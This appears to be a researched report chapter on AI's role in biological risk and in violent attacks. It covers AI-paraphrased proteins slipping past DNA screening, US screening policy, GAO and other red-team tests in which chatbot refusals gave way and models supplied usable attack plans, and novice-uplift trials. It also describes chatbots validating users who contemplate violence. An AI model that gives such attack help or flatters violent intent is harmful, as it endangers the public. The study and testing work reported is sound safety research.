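Biologists also have AI design tools. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* defines biological AI models as those trained on large amounts of biological data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins. These models increasingly predict results that used to require animal experiments. Like the drug software, they can be used to help or to harm people. A model that designs antibodies against influenza could instead help someone make a virus better at attaching to human cells.

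Someone with a biological design usually needs synthetic DNA to build it, and most laboratories order that DNA from specialised companies. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at one of these companies, explains how a responsible supplier checks an order. The company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

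In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could defeat the comparison by rewriting the sequences of hazardous proteins in ways that might preserve what the proteins do. Microsoft, which led the work, called it *The Paraphrase Project*, alluding to the way a student who paraphrases a copied essay may get past a plagiarism checker. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the AI generated more than 75,000 variants, which the screening software did not consistently catch. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands got through.

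The team then worked with four DNA companies to fix the screening software. Screening companies released the fixes before the paper was published, and detection improved greatly, but the updated software still missed a small fraction of the variants. At a hypothetical miss rate of 1%, 750 of 75,000 designs would still get through.

As in 2022, the tests took place on computers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Changing a protein's sequence often spoils its function, so the most heavily altered designs, which are the hardest to recognise, are presumably also the most likely to be harmless. The number of missed sequences therefore overstates the number of missed weapons by an unknown amount.

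Unlike the 2022 experiment, this one left defenders better off, because they found the weakness and repaired most of it before announcing it. The repair recognises altered versions of known threats. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, said a significant challenge ahead is predicting which newly created proteins might be harmful.

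### Whole genomes

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues moved from single proteins to complete viruses. The work first circulated in 2025 and appeared in *Science* in August 2026. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA as a chatbot's model does in text. The team used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Their template was a phage whose genome was the first DNA genome ever sequenced, in 1977.

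The researchers made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that some killed bacteria faster than the template did. A mixture of the new phages also overcame bacteria that had evolved to resist the template, and CAS, a scientific information service, notes that a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. Such mixtures could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

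The phage experiment answers part of the objection to the 2022 work because the researchers built and tested the AI's designs. About 5% worked, which is a high rate for something as intricate as a genome, but finding a working virus still required a laboratory that could build and test hundreds of designs that failed. The template was also small, harmless to people and unusually well understood. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports concern that similar methods might work for the smaller viruses that could cause pandemics, though the phage study does not settle whether they would.

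The team left viruses that cause human disease out of the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of these tools, describes the same exclusion for Evo 2. A model with such gaps should be worse at designing dangerous viruses. But a skilled user could train an open-weight model further to fill those gaps, so the exclusion protects best against unskilled users, who could do little with the model anyway.

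### Screening in law and practice in late 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made a human virus by chemical synthesis. Private developers had written screening software by the mid-2000s. Many suppliers later agreed on a common procedure, but in July 2026 Gammack still called the arrangement "largely an honor system". A company that skips the checks saves money and may win orders that a careful competitor turns down.

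The American government first tried to change this through research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health department, describes April 2024 rules that required federally funded life scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened. A May 2025 presidential order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

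NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, sets out the new policy:

- Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- These suppliers must screen orders above a set length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years.
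- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions.
- Screening companies must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- Violations can cost researchers their funding at once and bar them from federal money for up to five years.

The 2024 rules relied largely on suppliers' own statements of compliance, but NIST will now test their compliance. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

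Screening makes a would-be attacker put more effort into getting materials and makes them less likely to succeed. Reports to the FBI also raise the chance of capture. Aum's wariness of legitimate suppliers suggests that even the prospect of being reported can hinder an attacker.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, reports experts' worries that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use and that NIST may not get the money for its new duties. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that scientists can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would limit the damage from an outbreak whether or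 not it was deliberate.

Only legislation could bind every American supplier, and Congress has not passed any. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill, introduced in August, as still in committee. Leaders of DNA manufacturers, which would have to do the screening, signed an open letter supporting a mandate, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

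American law also applies only within the United States, but Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway if they need it to sell to American customers. She describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

Screening in practice still falls short. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for Sentinel Bio, a funder in this field, sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face about a 72% chance of detection (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would face almost no chance of detection.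 Monrad and colleagues therefore also want published information to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through.

### Raising the ceiling and widening access

In 2023, Sandbrink, whose account of tacit knowledge helps explain Aum's failure, distinguished two ways AI could make biological attacks worse. Design tools raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that a capable attacker could do, but a new genome is of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory and cannot build it. Chatbots widen access by explaining known methods to people who would otherwise not understand them, though a virologist gains little from an explanation of basic virology.

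In the formula for society's risk, a higher ceiling on harm increases the damage per success, while wider access increases the number of capable actors and their chance of success. An invented example shows why the combination matters. Ten skilled attackers each have a 5% chance of success, and 1,000 unskilled attackers each have a 0.01% chance. Each success initially kills 1,000 people. A design tool raises the deaths per success to 10,000 for attackers who can use it, and a chatbot raises each unskilled attacker's chance of success to 0.1%.

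| | Expected deaths from skilled attackers | Expected deaths from unskilled attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Design tool, which only the skilled can use | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |
| Chatbot, which helps only the unskilled | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Both, as separate tools | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| One system that lets the unskilled use the design tool | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

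In the last row, the unskilled attackers account for two thirds of the risk. This assumes that the deadlier design is no harder to make, which may well be false.

By 2026 some systems had begun to combine the two kinds of help. A language model can write the "bit of programming" that the 2022 experiment needed, and can run specialised design software for someone who doesn't know how. The Hindustan Times article describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory earlier in 2026. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a standard protein, and the cost of the ingredients fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. A general-purpose model contributed to specialist work, and machines did some of the manual work that Sandbrink expected to hold novices back.

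The distinction is therefore becoming less reliable for whole systems, though it still describes the separate tools well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reviews language models, design models, AI agents and automated laboratories together, and finds that developers and policymakers have set no clear, consistent boundaries for which capabilities are most dangerous. A rule written only for chatbots or only for design tools could miss what the two do together.

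But the Ginkgo project was far from giving a novice a weapon. Two companies with expert staff ran it, and people still had to keep the laboratory working. Its goal was also harmless and easy to measure, so the results of each round could guide the next. Someone developing a weapon has no such safe and simple test, and Aum never found out why its biological releases failed. They would also need a laboratory, and if they rented time in an automated one, its owner could check their identity and plans, much as a careful DNA supplier does.

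## Chatbots in the planning of shootings and bombings

Since January 2025, police, prosecutors and victims' lawyers have described several shootings, stabbings and bombings in which the attacker used a chatbot beforehand. These attackers had far less money and training than Aum Shinrikyo, and all of them chose conventional weapons, which ordinary people could obtain or make before chatbots existed.

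### The attacks

On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel and killed himself. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news summary of evidence to a British public inquiry, reports that he allegedly used ChatGPT in his planning. In May a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up explosives, and prosecutors charged a second man with supplying materials to him.

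The same month, a 16-year-old stabbed three pupils, all of whom survived, at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, reports that the attacker used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. In June, New York police arrested a man for throwing a home-made bomb onto subway tracks, and he claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. GNET finds it difficult to determine AI's specific effect in the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases.

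A shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 killed two people and wounded six. The accused has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin in October 2026. According to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026), court records show that he had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT since March 2024, an average of more than 30 a day. In the two hours before the attack, he asked it about operating firearms, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and when the student union was busiest.

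Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that if the chatbot were a person, it would face a charge as a principal in first-degree murder. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged a crime.

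Uthmeier compared the chatbot with a human accomplice, while OpenAI compared it with a search engine. OpenAI's comparison is the right one for judging how much risk the chatbot adds. But a person who answers such questions knowing their purpose can be guilty even if every answer is publicly available. Whether the accomplice comparison holds therefore depends largely on whether the messages made the purpose plain.

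The deadliest of these attacks took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police say that an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at her former school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured. Newsmax dates the attack to 10 February 2026 and other accounts also give February, but Head Topics places it in January. According to *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones found that the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months.

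### Why the counts differ

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counted 12 incidents involving 15 people. Six of the incidents were completed attacks, which killed 12 people. In November 2026, the Southport Inquiry heard much higher figures of over 30 cases and over 70 deaths. The British government set up the inquiry after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in 2024. The inquiry's second stage examines people fixated on violence.

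*S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech news report on the hearing by Novinky.cz, credits the higher figures to Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation in London, rather than to the inquiry itself. The organisation had already published them on 1 July in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), which added that the cases involved at least 11 AI tools. The evidence in November therefore repeated an existing count, which may leave out anything that happened after June.

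Tech Against Terrorism's tracker covers terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence, and includes any public case in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in a plot or an attack. It can therefore include a school shooter with no political cause, although many definitions of terrorism would exclude one.

A single large attack can also change the total a great deal. Head Topics lists a November 2025 bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi, which it links to al-Qaeda, among the cases before the inquiry. Someone involved reportedly researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. By most reports the bombing killed more than 12 people, so the ICCT's total cannot include it. The ICCT may have closed its list earlier, or it may require stronger evidence that AI played a part.

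Even with the Delhi attack included, the attacks named here account for fewer than half of the 70 deaths. Tech Against Terrorism does not list the remaining cases in its announcement. It describes the deaths as "linked" to the cases, which is a weaker claim than saying AI caused any of the deaths.

Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risk policy at OpenAI, told the inquiry that the number of cases was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. His argument is self-interested but good. If a third of a country's adults use a chatbot, then about a third of its attackers will probably use one too, even if it makes no difference to what they do. Neither count can show an effect, because neither compares attackers who used chatbots with similar attackers who didn't, or shows that attacks became more frequent or more deadly as chatbots spread.

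### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, tested whether chatbots would help plan an attack. Its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the staff randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario in which a bomb kills many people, and two to an attack on the electrical grid that causes economic harm. The GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

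All four chatbots at first refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. These safeguards then failed, and the investigators got usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that every chatbot suggested a specific place to attack, and three suggested a time. Experts told the GAO that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. The GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

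Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the study, said that a terrorist could log on and leave with "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The tests support a weaker claim because, according to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. When OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify which details had come from where, the GAO referred the company to its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information an attacker could use. It also said that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and that a real attack would depend on other circumstances besides the information.

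Anthropic objected that the GAO had not measured uplift, because it had not measured what the same people could do without a chatbot. This is the study's most serious limit. If the investigators could have made equally good plans in 15 hours with a search engine, the chatbots saved them only a few hours. The chatbots helped much more if the investigators would otherwise have needed several weeks or made a bomb that failed.

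The GAO accepted some of Anthropic's other criticisms, agreeing that the tests captured one point in time, could not rank the chatbots, and were too few for statistical significance. If safeguards fail half the time, they will fail in all four of four independent tests about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so four failures do not show that the safeguards nearly always fail.

The companies also said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the model refused the prompts that had led to three answers that fell short of OpenAI's policies. This is some evidence of progress, but an attacker would write different prompts. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it applies different levels of moderation to different accounts and counted the GAO's paid American accounts as lower risk. Google pointed to its usage rules and pre-release checks. Scripps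 News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic as asking for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

One company reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and found that the chatbot had answered a third harmlessly, refused a third, and steered the rest towards something safer. Kevin Walsh of the GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. Both can be true, because an attacker could end up with a usable plan even if the chatbot handled the average prompt safely.

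### A comparison with web search

Other testers have got similar results from more trials. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) describes hundreds of tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The testers posed as teenagers planning violence, and eight of ten popular chatbots gave them help they could act on.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to supply the comparison that the GAO's study lacked. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on the organisation's pilot study, the testers put single questions to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. They also used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between those findings and the models' answers.

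About a third of the answers gave an attacker more help than a search would have. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond what the searches had found in at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could follow.

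These averages are weak evidence about the chatbots that real attackers used. Only four of the 27 models were closed, meaning that people can use them only through a company's service. The other 23 were open-weight models, some of them small. Two of the 23 had already been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

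Head Topics reports that ChatGPT refused only 48% of the requests, compared with 80% for "other AI models". But 80% cannot be the average for the other models if all 27 averaged 57%, so it may be the rate for only the best of them. A refusal rate is also a crude measure, since a model can decline part of a request and answer the rest safely.

*Guardrails Under Test* calls all its figures lower bounds because the testers asked each question once and did not follow up. The figures may well be lower bounds on what the models will output, but not on harm, because nobody tried to carry out the instructions, and an answer can be more complete than web search results without making an attack more likely to succeed.

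The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about several simpler weapons. These refusal rates are a poor match for lone attacks, many of which involve a gun or a knife. But people need less advice to use a knife than to build a bomb, so an unsafe answer about explosives probably adds more danger.

### What AI changed for the attackers

Someone who already has a gun doesn't need to make a weapon, and a shooting requires very little expert advice, so the chance of killing someone is high even without AI. A chatbot might increase the number of victims by suggesting a busier time or place, which raises the damage per success in the formula for society's risk. The accused in Florida asked this kind of question, but he could have learned when the student union was busy by going there.

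A chatbot could help more with a bombing than with a shooting, because building a bomb takes knowledge and mistakes can kill the builder. However, the known bombing cases do not show that AI was decisive. The Las Vegas bomber was a soldier with years of special-forces service, the Palm Springs bomber allegedly had a human supplier, and the Delhi group also used YouTube. A chat log shows what the chatbot told the attacker. To know what the chatbot added, an investigator would also need evidence from outside the log of what the attacker already knew, whether he used the information and whether he could have found it elsewhere.

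How much it matters that AI saves planning time depends on the attacker. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had months, so planning in a day instead of a week would have made little difference to her. Speed matters more for someone acting on impulse, because the impulse may pass while he is still looking things up. The questions the accused in the Florida case asked in the last two hours are at least consistent with this, although he may already have had everything he needed by then.

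A chatbot may have more influence on whether a person attacks at all. Janet Haven, director of the research institute Data & Society, argued in an NPR interview that companies design chatbots to be agreeable and validating, which can become dangerous when a user is spiralling or contemplating harm (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*). *Guardrails Under Test* similarly argues that a model that refuses to give instructions may still settle someone's doubts or make them feel that another party takes their project seriously, and that small nudges add up over a long exchange.

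Aum's members got this kind of encouragement from one another. A lone attacker used to depend on books, forums or his own thoughts for it, but a chatbot can provide it at any hour, usually for as long as he wants. Such encouragement could make an attack seem more worthwhile or more likely to succeed without improving the plan.

But the evidence for this effect is weak. People who dwell on violence tend to talk about it with whoever or whatever is available, so months of violent conversation could as easily be a result of the intention to attack as a cause of it. The trackers also miss people whom a chatbot calmed down or persuaded to seek help, because there is no attack to record. The current figures would look the same even if chatbots prevented more attacks than they encouraged.

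Sceptics among terrorism researchers argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this but draws a different conclusion, because an open-weight model without safeguards, running on a person's own computer, is itself cheap and simple, and no company can see what its user asks. This is a good reason to expect wider use, but it does not show that attacks will become more deadly, which is what the sceptics doubt. The known facts about the shootings support the sceptics.

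### Conversations as evidence

A person who plans an attack with a hosted chatbot also discloses the plan to the company that runs it. Bond explains that OpenAI's system flags conversations about possible harm, human reviewers read them, and the company alerts the police in some cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

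OpenAI's announcement did not break this figure down. Head Topics reports that the referrals concerned credible and imminent plans for attacks. Outsiders can't tell how many attacks the referrals prevented, because they don't know how many led to an arrest or how many of the people referred had no real intention of hurting anyone.

Referrals matter even when the attacker expects to die and doesn't fear prison, because police who arrive beforehand can stop the attack. The attackers in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Tumbler Ridge all died, and only earlier intervention could have helped. After the Florida shooting, OpenAI gave police the account it believed belonged to the suspect, which may help a prosecution but came too late to protect anyone.

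OpenAI had an opportunity to intervene before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Lawsuits by victims' families allege that its automated system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", and that safety staff urged the company to tell the police. According to the suits, leaders deactivated the account instead, and she opened a second one and resumed the conversations. If so, the ban delayed her by only a few minutes and gave the police no information.

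Fishman told the Southport Inquiry that OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a referral at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for the failure to report the account. OpenAI says it has since broadened its criteria and would now refer the same case. British Columbia is suing the company in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges OpenAI failed to warn police after flagging the conversations.

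A company has reason to be careful about referring users to the police, because very few people who write about violence commit any. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning an attack. A filter catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would produce 450 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Referring every flagged user would expose tens of thousands of novelists, worried parents and angry teenagers to investigation, and would make the real cases hard for the police to find.

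Human reviewers are meant to narrow this list, and if the lawsuits are accurate, they had already done so before Tumbler Ridge. The difficulty of finding one dangerous user among millions is a poor excuse for what followed, because the company had already found her when it made the disputed decision.

People who plan violence sometimes confide in a friend or relative, who may call the police. When they confide in a chatbot, the company may be the only one in a position to call. Greater use of chatbots could therefore lower the chance of capture, q, if companies don't report what they learn, or raise it if they report it well. But as more people learn that companies report users to the police, careful attackers will have more reason to run a model on their own computers. Reporting will work best against people who are careless or who partly want someone to stop them.

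On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further restrictions on ChatGPT, which will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. It will also answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence. This is a change from the Florida case, where OpenAI argued in its defence that the answers were publicly available. Withholding public information makes sense if a chatbot's tailored answers and encouragement can do harm that a list of search results would not.

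### How close these attacks come to catastrophe

None of these attacks met the thresholds for a catastrophe in law or company policy. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured 27, which is below California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries even if every injury was serious. The tracker's total of just over 70 deaths averages about two per case, far below OpenAI's higher threshold.

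Conventional weapons can kill more than 50 people without any help from AI, as Breivik's did in Norway. The 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168. If a chatbot helped someone repeat that attack, the deaths would exceed the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The attack would still seem to fall outside the definition, because the law does not list advice on an ordinary bomb among the relevant kinds of AI involvement.

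AI could greatly increase the harm from shootings and bombings without making any single attack a catastrophe. If chatbots doubled the number of attempts and each killed 50% more people on average, the yearly death toll would triple. A threshold applied to each incident separately would not capture this increase.

The grid attack in the GAO's scenario could more plausibly cause a very large loss than a shooting could. A gunman mostly harms people near him, but a power failure can spread well beyond the equipment an attacker damages, and its cost depends on how quickly engineers restore supply. The GAO's experts said only that the attack would have an effect, not whether it would cause a local blackout or billions of dollars in losses.

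## Trials of AI help in biology

A gun or bomb harms people near where an attacker uses it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts such weapons with engineered pathogens, which can copy themselves and spread around the world. This difference makes a pandemic the standard example of how a small group could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose an attacker infects ten people with a new disease, and each infected person infects two more. After 20 rounds, the latest round alone contains about ten million cases (10 × 2²⁰). If the attacker had infected only one person, the outbreak would have reached that size between three and four rounds later. The attacker's resources therefore affect when the outbreak becomes large much more than how large it becomes. By contrast, doing ten times the damage with bombs takes roughly ten times as many bombs.

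Many real outbreaks die out by chance after a few cases, and the rest slow down as people become immune, avoid one another or get vaccinated. Contagion deters most attackers, because a disease that spreads freely will reach their own supporters. But for someone who wants mass death, contagion means that his money, manpower and equipment no longer limit the damage. His obstacle is making the pathogen in the first place, and researchers have tried to measure how much easier AI makes this.

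### The laboratory trial

AI's real effect on biological weapons remains unclear, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), partly because governments keep secret much of what they know about would-be attackers and nobody may ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, and most studies have tested only what people could write down or look up.

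*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people worked in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, though half came from biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use both chatbots and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

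The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no method, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

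The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, so the trial measured what the models could contribute with that layer of protection removed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, was one of two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

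Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 chatbot users did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Several other results, however, leaned in favour of the chatbot users. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Chatbot users also finished this task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, chatbot users had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of the DNA task.

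### What the null result can and cannot exclude

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Biologists and experienced forecasters surveyed in a companion study expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so much lower that the main comparison depends on only nine people who succeeded. Two more successes among the chatbot users would have put their group ahead, at 7.8%.

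Hong and colleagues calculated that, at such low completion rates, the trial's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect) was about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. If chatbots really had doubled the odds, the trial would probably have missed it.

The 95% confidence interval is also too wide to rule out that chatbots helped. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the chatbot group's completion rate to the internet group's. With the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the results are compatible with a true rate for chatbot users of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

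The trial is strong evidence against a dramatic effect. The forecasters' prediction implied that about 21 members of the chatbot group would complete the core sequence, and the researchers' planning figure implied 31, but only four did. The chatbots of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. In this model, chatbots multiply the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main comparison by coincidence.) The probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. These results suggest a modest benefit, though there may be none, and a benefit of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because completion rates were so low, so it is weaker evidence than a planned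 one.

Multiplying the per-task figure across a whole project would overstate the gain. If the tasks were independent, three successive gains of 1.42 would make success 2.9 times as likely. In the same model, the gain for the core sequence is only 1.32, probably because the same able people tend to succeed at every task. A very small chance of success remains very small after a gain of this size, although that is less reassuring when a single success could kill millions.

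The completion rates themselves are a poor guide to what a real attacker could do. The trial made the work easier in some ways. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project, and participants did not have to hide what they were doing. The trial also made the work harder in other ways, because participants worked alone for at most 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had a staff and years to work.

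The models in the trial were also more than a year old by November 2026. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

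### Why the chatbots helped so little

Wrong advice from the models was part of the reason. Participants readily got usable instructions for growing cells, but the models frequently made mistakes on the DNA task, which required them to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials. Chatbot users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

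*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations with the models. The reanalysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, was released on 6 November 2026. It confirms that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so novices were held back by more than a lack of hands-on skill. It also reports that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, with a newer model choosing the right materials and method where an older one had chosen wrongly.

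Bad advice therefore acted as an accidental safeguard, which is disappearing as models improve. A repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. But answering a recorded question correctly does not show that a model would help someone in a laboratory, who must also ask the right question and put the answer into practice.

The participants' behaviour suggests that this second difficulty is real. Four in ten chatbot users never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a novice can't describe. People who used the chatbots more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users came to think the chatbots helped them less, while the internet group grew more convinced that a chatbot would have helped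 them.

### Better results on paper

AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without chatbots. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one longer task each, either with chatbots or without them.

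Chatbots raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with chatbots scored 27.7%, those without scored 5.1%, and experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with chatbots beat the experts on three of the four tests where the two could be compared, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

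Chatbots made no difference on only one test, in which both groups received the scientific paper that the task relied on. The novices without AI scored slightly higher, at 58% against 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper meant participants had to read the right literature but no longer had to find it. If so, much of the chatbots' value on such tasks may come from finding the right document, and someone who already has it gains little. This result is less certain than the others because the instructions contained an error and the models refused some requests.

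This study and the laboratory trial used several of the same models, so the age of the models can't explain why only one found a large effect. Answering a question is only part of doing an experiment. The written tests measure help with the planning step of the four-step attack, and the laboratory trial measures help with the production step.

On most of the tests, a model working alone also scored higher than a novice using one, so the novices were not getting all the help the chatbots could give. Attackers could therefore do better with existing models, by learning to use them well or by leaving more of the work to them.

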